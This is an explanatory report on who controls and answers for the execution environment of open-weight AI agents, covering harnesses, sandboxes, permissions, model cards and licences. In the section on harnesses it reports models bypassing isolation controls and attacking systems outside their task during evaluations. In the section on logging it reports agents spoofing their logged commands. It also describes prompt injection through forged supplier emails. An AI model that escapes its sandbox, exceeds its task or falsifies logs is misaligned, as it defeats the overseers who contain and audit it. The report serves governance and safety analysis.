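# Who is responsible for the execution environment once model weights are released

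## What is the execution environment, and who controls each part of it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, whatever the licence says. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Most people instead use AI models through a website or programming interface that the developer (the organisation that trained the model) runs. The developer can then monitor how customers use the model, change the model, or cut off a customer's access. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on machines the developer cannot access.

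The execution environment is everything around the weights when a model runs. It matters more when a model works as an agent, as many now do, because agents read files, run programs and send messages, and the damage they can do depends largely on what the environment lets them reach. The environment includes the serving software that computes the model's output, the harness that turns this output into actions, the tools and credentials the harness can use, the network, the isolation between the agent and the rest of the machine, and the logs. Several organisations may each control some of these parts.

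### Why weights do nothing on their own

Weights are numerical values that a model learns in training and that determine its output for a given input, according to a 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. A weights file is a long list of numbers that does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable hardware and starts the serving software, a program that takes in text, does the arithmetic and returns the result.

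Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that released components are of no use until someone makes them accessible. The hardware needed to run a model can be expensive. They calculated that in early 2025 Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, required at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, about $200,000 of hardware, even in a reduced-precision form. DeepSeek v3, another large open-weight model, required at least $256,000 of hardware, while small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. Cost therefore partly determines whether a firm runs a model itself or pays a host to do it.

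A running model produces only output, usually text. The harness is the program that turns the text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) divide the harness into eight components, including the tool interfaces, the sandbox (the technical boundary around files, network and processes) and the permission model (the rules for what the agent may do without asking). They cite a test of 50 programming tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, although the comparison did not control for computing effort.

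There is less evidence that the harness also changes safety, and it comes from a developer's tests of its own models. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and some third-party systems. OpenAI later reported, from preliminary experiments, that the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold when they ran in a production harness with its standing instructions rather than in the research set-up. Gertler and colleagues caution that this figure applies only to that evaluation and does not measure what a good harness achieves in general.

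### One action, step by step

For example, a small firm that imports kitchen equipment might use an agent that reads email from suppliers, runs short scripts to match invoices with orders, and can change the suppliers' bank details in the firm's payment records. Someone might then email the firm in a supplier's name to say that the supplier has changed banks.

The harness begins by assembling a prompt, which contains the firm's instructions, a description of each available tool and the text of the email. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this stage for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness. Codex CLI's tools come from the harness itself, the service that runs the model, and the user, who usually adds them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools. So even at this stage, more than one party affects which tools the model can call.

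The serving software converts the prompt to numbers, runs them through the weights and converts the result back to text. That text may be a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. In this case, the call names the payment tool and supplies the supplier's name and a new account number. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The payment record is therefore still unchanged at this stage.

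In a self-hosted system, the serving software does little more than recognise the model's tool call. For vLLM, an open-source serving program, *Tool Calling* states that the caller is responsible for defining the tools and handling the calls. Some settings make vLLM force the model's output into the right format. This ensures that software can parse the call, but a well-formed call can still be unwise, for example if it contains a thief's account number.

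Next the harness checks permissions. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of the field, it may apply a fixed rule, validate the arguments or wait for a person to approve. The importer could let its agent read email freely but require a manager's approval for every change to bank details. It could also turn approval off if it finds the requests a nuisance.

If the call passes, the tool runs with somebody's credential on somebody's network. The accounting system accepts any request with a valid key, so a mistaken call can alter only what that key gives access to. The sandbox may not help here. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, which runs commands on the machine, and that tools connected through MCP must enforce their own limits. An importer with a similar harness could run its scripts inside a sandbox but have a payment tool,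 connected through MCP, that runs outside it.

Gertler and colleagues explain why a sandbox and a permission rule fail separately. A correctly isolated process can still do something destructive inside its workspace, which is a permission failure, and no approval rule can contain a process that has escaped its sandbox. For the importer, a changed bank record is most likely to be a permission failure, in which the agent had legitimate access and used it wrongly. The email itself may cause this, because its text enters the same prompt as the firm's instructions. Gertler and colleagues cite a reported vulnerability of this kind in a link between the Cursor code editor and a Supabase database. The system did not separate user input from trusted commands, so a stranger's text could trigger database operations under the agent's permissions.

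Finally, the harness adds the tool's result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns an answer instead of another call. A log may record all of this. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, reports that production systems record every model invocation and tool call. An investigator would need these records after a fraudulent payment. But logs can be trusted only as far as the boundary around them prevents agents from falsifying them. Independent investigators of the OpenAI incident found that agents had shared techniques for making the recorded commands differ from those that ran. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some spoofing of this kind, all of it small in scale.

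### The same agent in three set-ups

The importer could buy access to a closed model from its developer, but the developer often controls little of what the agent interacts with. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool use on its platform involves tools that customers define and run. Anthropic runs only certain tools, such as web search and a code sandbox, on its own servers. The importer's scripts could therefore run on Anthropic's machines while the payment tool ran on the importer's. A developer controls more if it sells a finished agent, including the harness.

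Under managed inference, a hosting provider runs an open-weight model on its own machines and sells access through its own interface. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, is one example. AWS's *Tool use* distinguishes tools that the customer's application runs from tools that Bedrock runs on the customer's behalf. *Amazon Bedrock now supports server-side custom tools using the Responses API* (2026) announced in January 2026 that customers using OpenAI's two gpt-oss models could submit their own functions for Bedrock to call. According to AWS's *Server-side tool use*, before Bedrock runs a function, it checks that the function has the same access policy as the application that calls it. The host therefore runs the function within permissions that the customer has written.

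In the self-hosted version, the importer downloads the weights and runs them with a program such as vLLM on a computer it owns or rents. It also picks a harness, which need not come from the model's developer. Bolin points out that Codex CLI works with any endpoint that follows OpenAI's Responses interface, and vLLM supports that interface. The importer could therefore run a Chinese open-weight model inside an American company's harness without either company's involvement.

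Control over the parts of the environment then divides roughly as follows, where "firm" means the importer. Contracts may limit how each party can use its control.

| Part | Closed developer's service | Managed inference of an open-weight model | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Developer for the model and the tools it runs; firm for its own tools | Hosting provider for the model servers and the tools it executes; firm for its own tools | Firm; on rented machines, the landlord controls the layer underneath |
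| Network access | Developer for its own search and code tools; firm for the rest | Firm, through its account settings and its own network | Firm |
| Tool permissions | Firm chooses and approves tools, from those it builds and those the developer offers | Firm, through its harness and the host's access policies | Firm, starting from the harness maker's defaults |
| Credentials for email and payments | Firm | Firm; the host may run tools under the firm's policy | Firm |
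| Logging | Developer can record what passes through its service; firm records its own tools | Hosting provider can record model traffic; firm records its own tools | Firm, if it keeps logs |
| Updates | Developer for the model; firm for its own code | Hosting provider decides which model versions to offer; firm for its own code | Firm, for model, serving software and harness |
| Shutdown | Developer can end access; firm can stop its agent | Hosting provider can end access; firm can stop its agent | Firm; a landlord can switch off a rented machine |

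The row for credentials barely changes from left to right. The importer decides in every set-up whether the agent can alter a bank record, so moving to an open-weight model does not give the firm a new power. AWS similarly says of its newer tool gateway, in *Amazon Bedrock now supports server-side tool execution with AgentCore Gateway* (2026), that customers keep full control over tool access through their own configuration. The set-ups differ in whether anyone outside the firm can see the traffic and stop it. A closed developer can do both. A managed host can too, for the model it serves, and hosting contracts determine when it does. When a firm hosts the model on its own machines, only the firm can do either.

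### The parties

There may be several other parties between the developer and the importer. A fine-tuner changes released weights by further training, merging, editing or compression, then uses or republishes the resulting derivative model. The term "hosting provider" covers businesses that differ widely in how much they can see of what an agent does. A managed inference provider processes every prompt. A company that rents out machines sees a customer's account and how much computing power it uses, and would normally have to look inside the machine to learn more. A model hub, such as Hugging Face when it serves as a library of downloadable models, distributes weight files and cannot see what happens to a copy afterwards.

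The makers of serving software and harnesses write the permission checks and choose the defaults, but usually don't run anything for the user. The operator is the person or organisation that configures and runs the finished system, here the importer. One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI developed gpt-oss and makes Codex, and AWS sells both managed inference and rented machines.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, has made the most detailed attempt to assign responsibilities along this chain. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which it published after a workshop with GitHub in April 2024, allocates fifteen safety measures among model providers, model adapters, model hosting services and application developers. These four groups correspond fairly well to developers, fine-tuners, some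 hosting providers, and operators, although an application developer may build a product that another organisation operates.

Makers of serving software and harnesses have no category of their own in this scheme. A longer list of actors in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* adds compute providers, data providers, distribution platforms, users, and suppliers of tools for managing and evaluating models. The closest entries are "adapters & optimizers", who make models work on different hardware, and the suppliers of management and evaluation tools, where the examples given are leaderboards, testing organisations and auditors. Partnership on AI was writing in 2024, when most attention was on harmful content and little on agents with access to payment systems, so the gap matters more today. If a harness ships with approvals switched off and thousands of operators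 never change the setting, its maker has in effect decided for all of them that the agent can act without approval.

Long chains also make it harder to say who is accountable. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, frequently across jurisdictions, and that any actor along the way can introduce harmful behaviour.

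### Control, duty and liability

Much of the confusion about responsibility for open models comes from using that word to mean control, duty and liability. Control is the practical ability to change or stop a part of the environment. A duty is an obligation to act, which may come from law, a contract or professional practice. For agents, the duty of most interest is a containment duty, which is to limit what a running model can reach and to notice when it goes further. Liability concerns who ultimately pays when something fails, whether through a court judgment, a contract or an insurance policy.

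Suppose the importer self-hosts its agent, and an outside IT contractor holds the only administrator account for the harness. The importer has promised suppliers in its purchase contracts to confirm any change of bank details by telephone. It has also bought insurance against payment fraud. The contractor, tired of complaints about pop-up approval requests, lets payment changes go through without them. The forged email arrives, nobody telephones the supplier, and the next payment goes to a thief.

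In this case, the contractor controlled the setting that would have stopped the change, the importer had the duty to check, and the insurer pays. Any of these could have been different. If the policy had excluded losses caused by automated systems, the importer might have had to bear the cost, but the contractor would still have controlled the setting and the importer would still have had the duty to check.

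### What the developer gives up at release

According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a developer that serves its own model can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. The developer has none of these powers over copies that others have downloaded.

The clearest loss for a developer that releases weights is the ability to recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI returned to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which Hugging Face users were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not take back. A hub can delete its copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a significant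 barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find the weights elsewhere. Sometimes there is no central copy to delete. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that NTIA describes as designed to evade control by any one party.

Releasing the weights also removes central monitoring. A developer that sells access can identify its customers, look for patterns of misuse across all of them and block an account. Nobody has that overview of an open-weight model. Managed hosts see their own customers' traffic, and internet scans can find servers that operators have left exposed, but a model on a private machine may leave no trace outside it. The loss is smaller for the largest models, since many users turn to commercial data centres for the hardware to run them. Even then, the developer can see that use only if the host agrees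 to share what it sees.

The developer can no longer force an update either. It can publish a corrected model, and it can ship filters alongside the weights, which users are free to disable. For many operators, the lack of forced updates is part of the attraction. Solaiman and colleagues list access to an unchanging version and greater privacy for sensitive data as benefits of local hosting. The importer's bookkeeping will not suddenly change because a company abroad has adjusted its model. But if the developer discovers that the model readily obeys instructions hidden in emails, and releases a version that does not, the importer's agent will go on obeying them until somebody at the firm hears of the problem and installs the new version.

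## What can the developer still do once the weights are public?

A developer that releases weights keeps full control of any service it runs itself. Z.AI, which developed the open-weight model GLM-5.3, also sells access to the model through its own interface (DeepLearning.AI, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, 2026) and can refuse customers there. A developer can influence copies on other people's machines only through what it built into the weights before release and through any advice or software that operators choose to accept from it.

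### Which measures survive release

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) divides a developer's options into three classes. Model-based measures change the weights. Scaffolding-based measures are separate safeguards that the developer publishes alongside the model, such as content filters. Procedural measures concern how the developer tests, documents and releases the model. Whether a measure remains effective after release depends mostly on which class it belongs to.

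| Measure | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Stays in every copy and is relatively hard to undo |
| Safety training, such as training to refuse harmful requests | Stays in every copy until somebody trains it away |
| Guard models and content filters | Work only if the operator installs them and leaves them on |
| Recommended system prompts and reference harnesses | The operator can replace or ignore them |
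| Account checks and usage monitoring | Lost for downloaded copies; still work on the developer's own service |
| Audits and staged release | Can prevent or delay a release but cannot reverse one |
| Documentation | Stays on the developer's page but may not accompany modified copies |

Filtering removes material on a hazardous subject, such as biological weapons, from the data before training starts, so the model learns little about it. An attacker may later try to bring out harmful behaviour through further training, known as adversarial fine-tuning. In work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute found that filtering could be over ten times more effective at resisting this than defences added after training. By contrast, an attacker can undo current safety fine-tuning within minutes, using a few dozen training examples.

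Filtering has limits, however. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that it works best when a developer removes an entire scientific field, and less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of gpt-oss's training data, but a test that Casper and colleagues cite found one implementation of filtering ineffective on that model. They also leave open whether filtering can work against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

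A model that never learned a dangerous fact can still use it if a search tool or document supplies it while the model is running, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. An operator who runs a filtered model as an agent with web access may therefore partly undo the filtering without changing the weights.

Developers now also train models to behave safely as agents. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents that run on personal computers. Meta describes the model's abilities, limits and risks in its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026). Meta trained the model on examples of respecting tool boundaries, handling permissions and resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. On a benchmark of such attacks, 28.4% still succeeded against Muse Glimmer,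 compared with 25.6% against Google's Gemma4-31B and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B.

OpenAI took a related approach with gpt-oss, training the models to rank instructions by source, with tool output at the bottom, so that text in an email should not override the operator's instructions. But The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with gpt-oss* notes that gpt-oss follows this ranking less reliably than o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. If the importer of kitchen equipment ran its agent on either company's model, the training would come with the download and would probably stop the agent from acting on some forged emails, but the firm would still need a manager to approve changes to bank details.

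Casper and colleagues leave filters and other scaffolding out of their list of sixteen open technical problems because users can switch them off. That makes sense for malicious users, but the importer does not want to be robbed and has no reason to disable a safeguard that works. The UK AI Security Institute considers scaffolding useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a starting point for companies that build products on the model. A developer can therefore still influence careful operators after release, and perhaps inattentive ones too if the safe setting is the default.

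The developer can also monitor modified versions that others host publicly, infer likely misuse from abuse of similar closed models, and share warnings with other companies, as Tse and colleagues suggest. Watermarks in the weights can help an investigator trace a modified model to its source, although a determined person can remove them. If a released model proves harmful, the UK AI Security Institute suggests that its developer stop offering the download and publish a safer replacement, to make the old model obsolete sooner. None of these measures lets the developer see or change the tools and credentials that a particular operator has connected to the model.

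### How the deployment environment affects the decision to release

The developer keeps so little control after release that its main decision is whether to release the weights at all. In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework by Tse and colleagues that deals with this decision for open-weight models near the frontier of capability. It adapts an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, which relied on three safeguards for mid-level risks: identity checks, filters on the developer's interface and oversight of where customers deployed the model. The developer loses all three when it releases the weights.

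Tse and colleagues judge risk by four factors:

- **Deployment environment:** where and under what constraints the model runs, including the field of use, the users, the infrastructure, the regulations and the available oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could set off the harm, from a criminal to a human error.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes the harm possible.
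- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb. The developer judges this by weighing all four factors together rather than passing or failing the model on each one.

Tse and colleagues observe that a change in the deployment environment can greatly alter a model's risk even if its capabilities stay the same. The deployment environment is broader than the execution environment, since it includes the law and the kind of user, but the reasoning applies directly to tool access. The importer's agent, for example, becomes more dangerous when somebody gives it the key to the payment records, although its weights haven't changed.

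If a closed model can write working attacks on common software, its developer can reduce the risk by controlling access. Once the weights are public, people can use the same ability in any environment, including those with no oversight. This is one reason Tse and colleagues set a lower capability threshold for open release.

The range of possible attackers also widens. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result, so an ordinary user does not need to know how to remove them. The developer must therefore assess what a well-resourced actor could do with the weights through further training, as well as how the model behaves as released.

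Tse and colleagues do not say how far the threshold should fall, and they accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. They also allow that thresholds could rise, because defenders can use open models to find and repair weaknesses, and outside researchers may make the models safer over time.

The framework's recommended worst-case tests concentrate on changes to the model, such as fine-tuning, merging and compression. It does not recommend testing an unmodified model in a harness with broad permissions and no approvals. It also leaves out loss-of-control risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse. A developer could follow the framework closely and still know little about how its model behaves in a set-up like the importer's.

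The assessment places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody removes the safeguards, and the developer can release the weights with ordinary documentation and follow-up. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures. The developer might give access only to vetted researchers, release in stages, or offer the model through its own interface while it considers whether to release the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, only hosts, defenders and others in the ecosystem can respond.

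### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 but planned to withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. In Z.AI's tests, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known vulnerabilities, ahead of every other model in the comparison. On ExploitBench, which measures how well models attack such vulnerabilities, it scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's score but well below the 76.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

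Selected security partners examined the model in controlled settings before the developer widened access and then released the weights. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds before (quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

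A delay like this can give defenders a head start. Z.AI said that its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and it offered to scan the code of open-source maintainers. But noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article by a technology consultancy, dates the release of the weights to 25 August, only eleven days after the announcement. By 2 September people had downloaded the full model from Hugging Face more than 94,000 times, and others had published compressed versions. Z.AI attached a licence condition that applies only to very large hosting businesses.

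A staged release that restricts access to vetted partners protects the public only while the restriction lasts. If GLM-5.3 was too risky for general release on 14 August, either a lower estimate of the risk or a safeguard that would still work after release must have made it acceptable by 25 August. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI published the weights after completing its safety evaluations and preparations, but do not say what the evaluations found or which zone the model was in. Z.AI also co-wrote the framework, so the example is partly the company's assessment of itself.

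Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged at the announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Tse and colleagues call it "an open question" who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes after release. They recommend that fine-tuners, hosts and operators each set up their own internal oversight, because the developer's oversight does not extend to those who use the released weights.

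### What developers tell operators about the environment

Developers can at least explain how to run a model safely. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, for example, has called on developers and open-source communities to tell users about the security responsibilities that come with downloading a model. For an agent, the most useful advice would cover which actions need approval, how to isolate the agent from the rest of the machine, and what to log.

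OpenAI warns in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that some developers and businesses will have to add safeguards to match the protections built into its own products, but it gives few instructions for doing so. It trained the models to use a web browser, a Python tool that runs code, and any functions an operator defines, and it supplies what it calls basic reference harnesses. Its description of these tools does not specify which calls should need approval or what an operator should log.

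The software around gpt-oss fills part of the gap. SGLang is another open-source serving program, and its *GPT OSS Usage* instructions explain that the Python tool runs by default in a sandbox made with Docker, a common program for isolating software. The makers of SGLang chose this safe default, but any operator can change one setting to run the tool directly on the host machine instead.

Meta comes closest to giving advice on permissions. It recommends deploying Muse Glimmer only as part of a larger system with additional guardrails, and suggests that a person confirm irreversible actions when the agent can act in the real world, as the importer's agent can. Meta's example command also makes the model server accept connections only from the same computer. But the card gives no advice on sandboxing the agent's tools or recording what they do.

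Other instructions on the same web page can easily undercut the developer's. Ready-made commands for running the model in third-party programs appear above Meta's recommendation, so an operator who copies them may never scroll down to it. One command starts a program that listens on every network connection the computer has. Another sets up OpenClaw, a popular agent harness, with an option called "accept-risk" already switched on.

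Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), names several programs that can serve the model but gives no advice on tool permissions, isolation or logging. Its footnotes do describe precautions Z.AI took in its own tests. For several benchmarks, Z.AI ran the agent inside an isolated container, and for the hacking tests it let the agent reach only a short list of websites needed to install tools. In one coding test, it used fixed rules and a second model to block unauthorised downloads. Z.AI took these precautions to stop the model from cheating, but an operator would use much the same ones to contain an agent. The card presents them as benchmark details, so a reader could easily miss that they might be worth copying.

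### What 500 model cards contain

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied documentation on a larger scale, checking the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 for safety-related keywords, an acceptable use policy and a licence. They took the keywords from a list of AI risks by NIST, the US standards agency.

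Of the 500 models, 498 had a card of some kind and 425 had an explicit licence. Safety-specific fields appeared for 376 models (75.2%), but only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy. Chae and colleagues did not count Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Counting it would raise the share of models with a policy to about 40%, but the lower figure is more realistic for an operator who reads only the card.

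Safety documentation varied by developer. Model cards from Meta and Google tended to contain more of the keywords, and Qwen cards fewer. DeepSeek's models ranged from sparsely to extensively documented. Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and how thorough its card was, so operators cannot assume that a popular model comes with better instructions.

Keyword counts tend to overstate how well model cards cover safety, because a card can mention a risk without explaining what to do about it. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often gave broad warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, without describing the tests behind them or the conditions in which safety breaks down. They propose a standard "safety card" that would describe which other models influenced a model, how its developer aligned it, and how it behaved under realistic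 misuse. This would help operators choose a model, but because the card mainly describes the model itself, they would still need to know which permissions and isolation the developer had assumed.

### Does documentation discharge the developer's duty?

A developer could argue that it has met its responsibility once it has tested a model and described the risks clearly. The operator decides which tools to connect, and only the operator knows what they can do. OpenAI gives a similar reason for publishing a model card for gpt-oss instead of a "system card", because other parties will build the systems and decide how to keep them safe. Meta cannot know that a firm importing kitchen equipment has given Muse Glimmer access to its payment records. If the firm read the advice to have a person confirm irreversible actions and ignored it, it is hard to see what else Meta should have written.

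This argument depends on operators receiving the advice and being able to use it. With Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, an operator can download and start Muse Glimmer with a single command, without opening its card. Modified copies may have no card at all. Chae and colleagues discuss the broader objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people, and reply that those who build on open models are more sophisticated than ordinary consumers. That is plausible for a software company, but much less so for a small importer whose IT contractor set up the agent in an afternoon.

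Documentation also does not stop someone who intends harm. A warning will not deter a criminal who wants GLM-5.3 for its hacking ability, and the criminal might find the benchmark results useful. The developer can effectively reduce this kind of risk only before release, through choices such as what to leave out of the training data, how hard to test the model, and whether to publish the weights.

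Critics of the documentation argument can reply that the developer alone chose to make an irreversible release. Before release, it had complete control of the model and usually knew more about it than anyone else. For example, OpenAI used its own advanced training methods to make a version of gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker might achieve. Few operators could repeat that test. On this view, losing control of the model does not excuse the developer, because it gave up that control knowingly.

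The reply is strong, but less so where a release adds little to what people can already obtain. OpenAI found that, on most of its biology evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to the version of gpt-oss-120b it had deliberately made more dangerous, so withholding gpt-oss would have prevented little. Z.AI had a weaker claim to this defence, because GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Moonshot's Kimi K3, then the leading open-weight model on general benchmarks, scored 32.2%. Tse and colleagues add that small increases in risk can accumulate over many releases, even when each looks acceptable by itself. If developers compare each model only with the last one released, they may never find a reason to stop releasing them.

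The reply is also weaker for configuration than for capability. By releasing Muse Glimmer, Meta made it possible for the importer to run an agent, but it did not give that agent the power to change bank details or turn off the manager's approval. Good documentation can largely meet the developer's duty on configuration risks if it is specific enough to act on, but it cannot make up for a careless decision to release a dangerous capability.

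Most current model cards don't meet even the more modest duty to inform. A developer that has tested its model as an agent knows what tools the agent had, what it could access and how often attacks succeeded. Z.AI could tell operators in a few sentences that it tested GLM-5.3 in containers with a short list of permitted websites, and that they should not assume the same behaviour without those restrictions.

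## Do licence terms reach the people who run the model?

A model card can only advise people on how to use a model, so a developer that wants to impose an obligation has to put it in the licence, which gives others permission to copy, change and run the weights. A licence could require every operator to run agents in a sandbox or to have a person approve payments, but none of the main licences for open-weight models requires either. The restrictions they do contain have an uncertain legal basis, and are often no longer visible once other people have modified the model.

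### What the main licences require

Open-weight licences fall into roughly four families.

| Family | What it forbids | What it passes on to derivatives | What it disclaims | Isolation, human approval or tool limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive (MIT, Apache 2.0) | No particular uses | Copyright and licence notices | Warranties and liability | None |
| Modified permissive (Kimi K3) | Unlawful use; commercial use by large hosting businesses without a separate agreement | Notices, plus the hosting and display conditions | Warranties and liability, including for outputs | None |
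| Company licence with a use policy (Llama, Gemma) | A list of harmful uses | Notices and the use policy | Responsibility for what users do with the model | No isolation or approval of agent actions; Llama 4's policy bars use with tools designed for harm |
| Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) | A list of harmful uses, sometimes including fully automated decisions | The use restrictions | Warranties and liability | No isolation or tool limits; human review for a few uses |

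Permissive licences come from ordinary software and allow almost anything. DeepSeek released R1 under MIT, and Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B under Apache 2.0. People who pass on copies must keep the notices, and Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark any files they changed. But a fine-tuner doesn't have to impose any rules on later users.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, moved away from the permissive approach in two stages. For Kimi K2, in July 2025, it used the MIT text but added a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* still classes that licence as permissive. For Kimi K3, a year later, Moonshot kept the display rule and added a condition on hosting. Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot also stopped calling the licence "modified MIT".

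The full licence, in Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, applies the hosting condition to any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, which means giving others access to a language model and meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. If the company and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 or a derivative commercially. The threshold counts all their revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* says almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. Even so, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter when the weights came out, though it is unclear from this which of them had signed agreements.

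The condition does not apply to internal use, or to products that only build the model into a specific feature or harness. The importer of kitchen equipment could therefore run K3 in its own agent without contacting Moonshot, and a company that sells finished agents could usually do the same. The public licence's conditions mainly concern money and attribution. Moonshot could use its separate agreements to demand safeguards from large hosts, but the public licence does not require it to.

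Company licences add a list of forbidden uses. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* and *Llama 3.2 Community License* both require compliance with a separate acceptable use policy. One clause in the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using the model with third-party tools designed to generate unlawful content or to engage in unlawful or harmful conduct. The clause would not affect the importer, because its accounting program is a lawful tool, even if an agent could do a lot of damage with it.

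Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers an older model, comes slightly closer to a containment duty. Users agree not to "use, or allow others to use" the model for the purposes it prohibits. An operator who left a Llama 2 server open to strangers might break this promise if one of them used it for fraud. But the promise concerns who uses the model and for what, so an operator could keep it while giving an agent far more access than the agent needs.

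Company licences also move responsibility towards the user. Google's April 2024 terms for its Gemma models, quoted in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024), make users solely responsible for the outputs. Meta's Llama licences go further. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) points out that they require users to cover any claim that a third party brings over their use of the model. If a supplier sued Meta over the importer's agent and a court upheld this term, the importer would have to bear the cost. The licence contains no guidance on how to avoid the accident that led to the claim.

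Research groups developed Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, to combine open release with restrictions on use. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues ran a website that generates these licences from ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones (*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, 2025). People created 308 licences with it in fourteen months. The compulsory clauses forbid uses such as weaponry, deception for economic gain and impersonating someone without consent.

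Two of the compulsory clauses could affect how an operator sets up an agent. One forbids letting the model converse autonomously with people unless they know it is a machine and agree to it. The importer's agent would therefore have to identify itself before it wrote to suppliers. The other forbids fully automated decisions that create, modify or end a binding obligation. Paying an invoice ends a debt, so an agent that paid invoices by itself would arguably break the licence. The simplest remedy would be to have a person approve each payment. Changing a supplier's bank details might not require approval, because the importer would still owe the same money to the same supplier, even though the change could let a thief receive the payment.

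Other licences require human involvement in specific situations. An optional RAIL clause forbids medical advice without human validation. Klyman found that BigScience, BigCode and Databricks, which all released open models, have policies that prohibit automated posting online. But none of the four families has a general requirement to isolate a running model, have a person approve an agent's actions, or limit the tools it can use.

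One reason is that developers wrote most of these terms with harmful content in mind. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers in April 2024 and identified 127 distinct restrictions. The most common, each found in 26 policies, were bans on misinformation and harassment. The twelve developers with open-weight flagship models averaged 24.5 restrictions, compared with 20 for the others. Klyman suggests this may be partly because developers lose little by adding a ban they cannot enforce against individual users.

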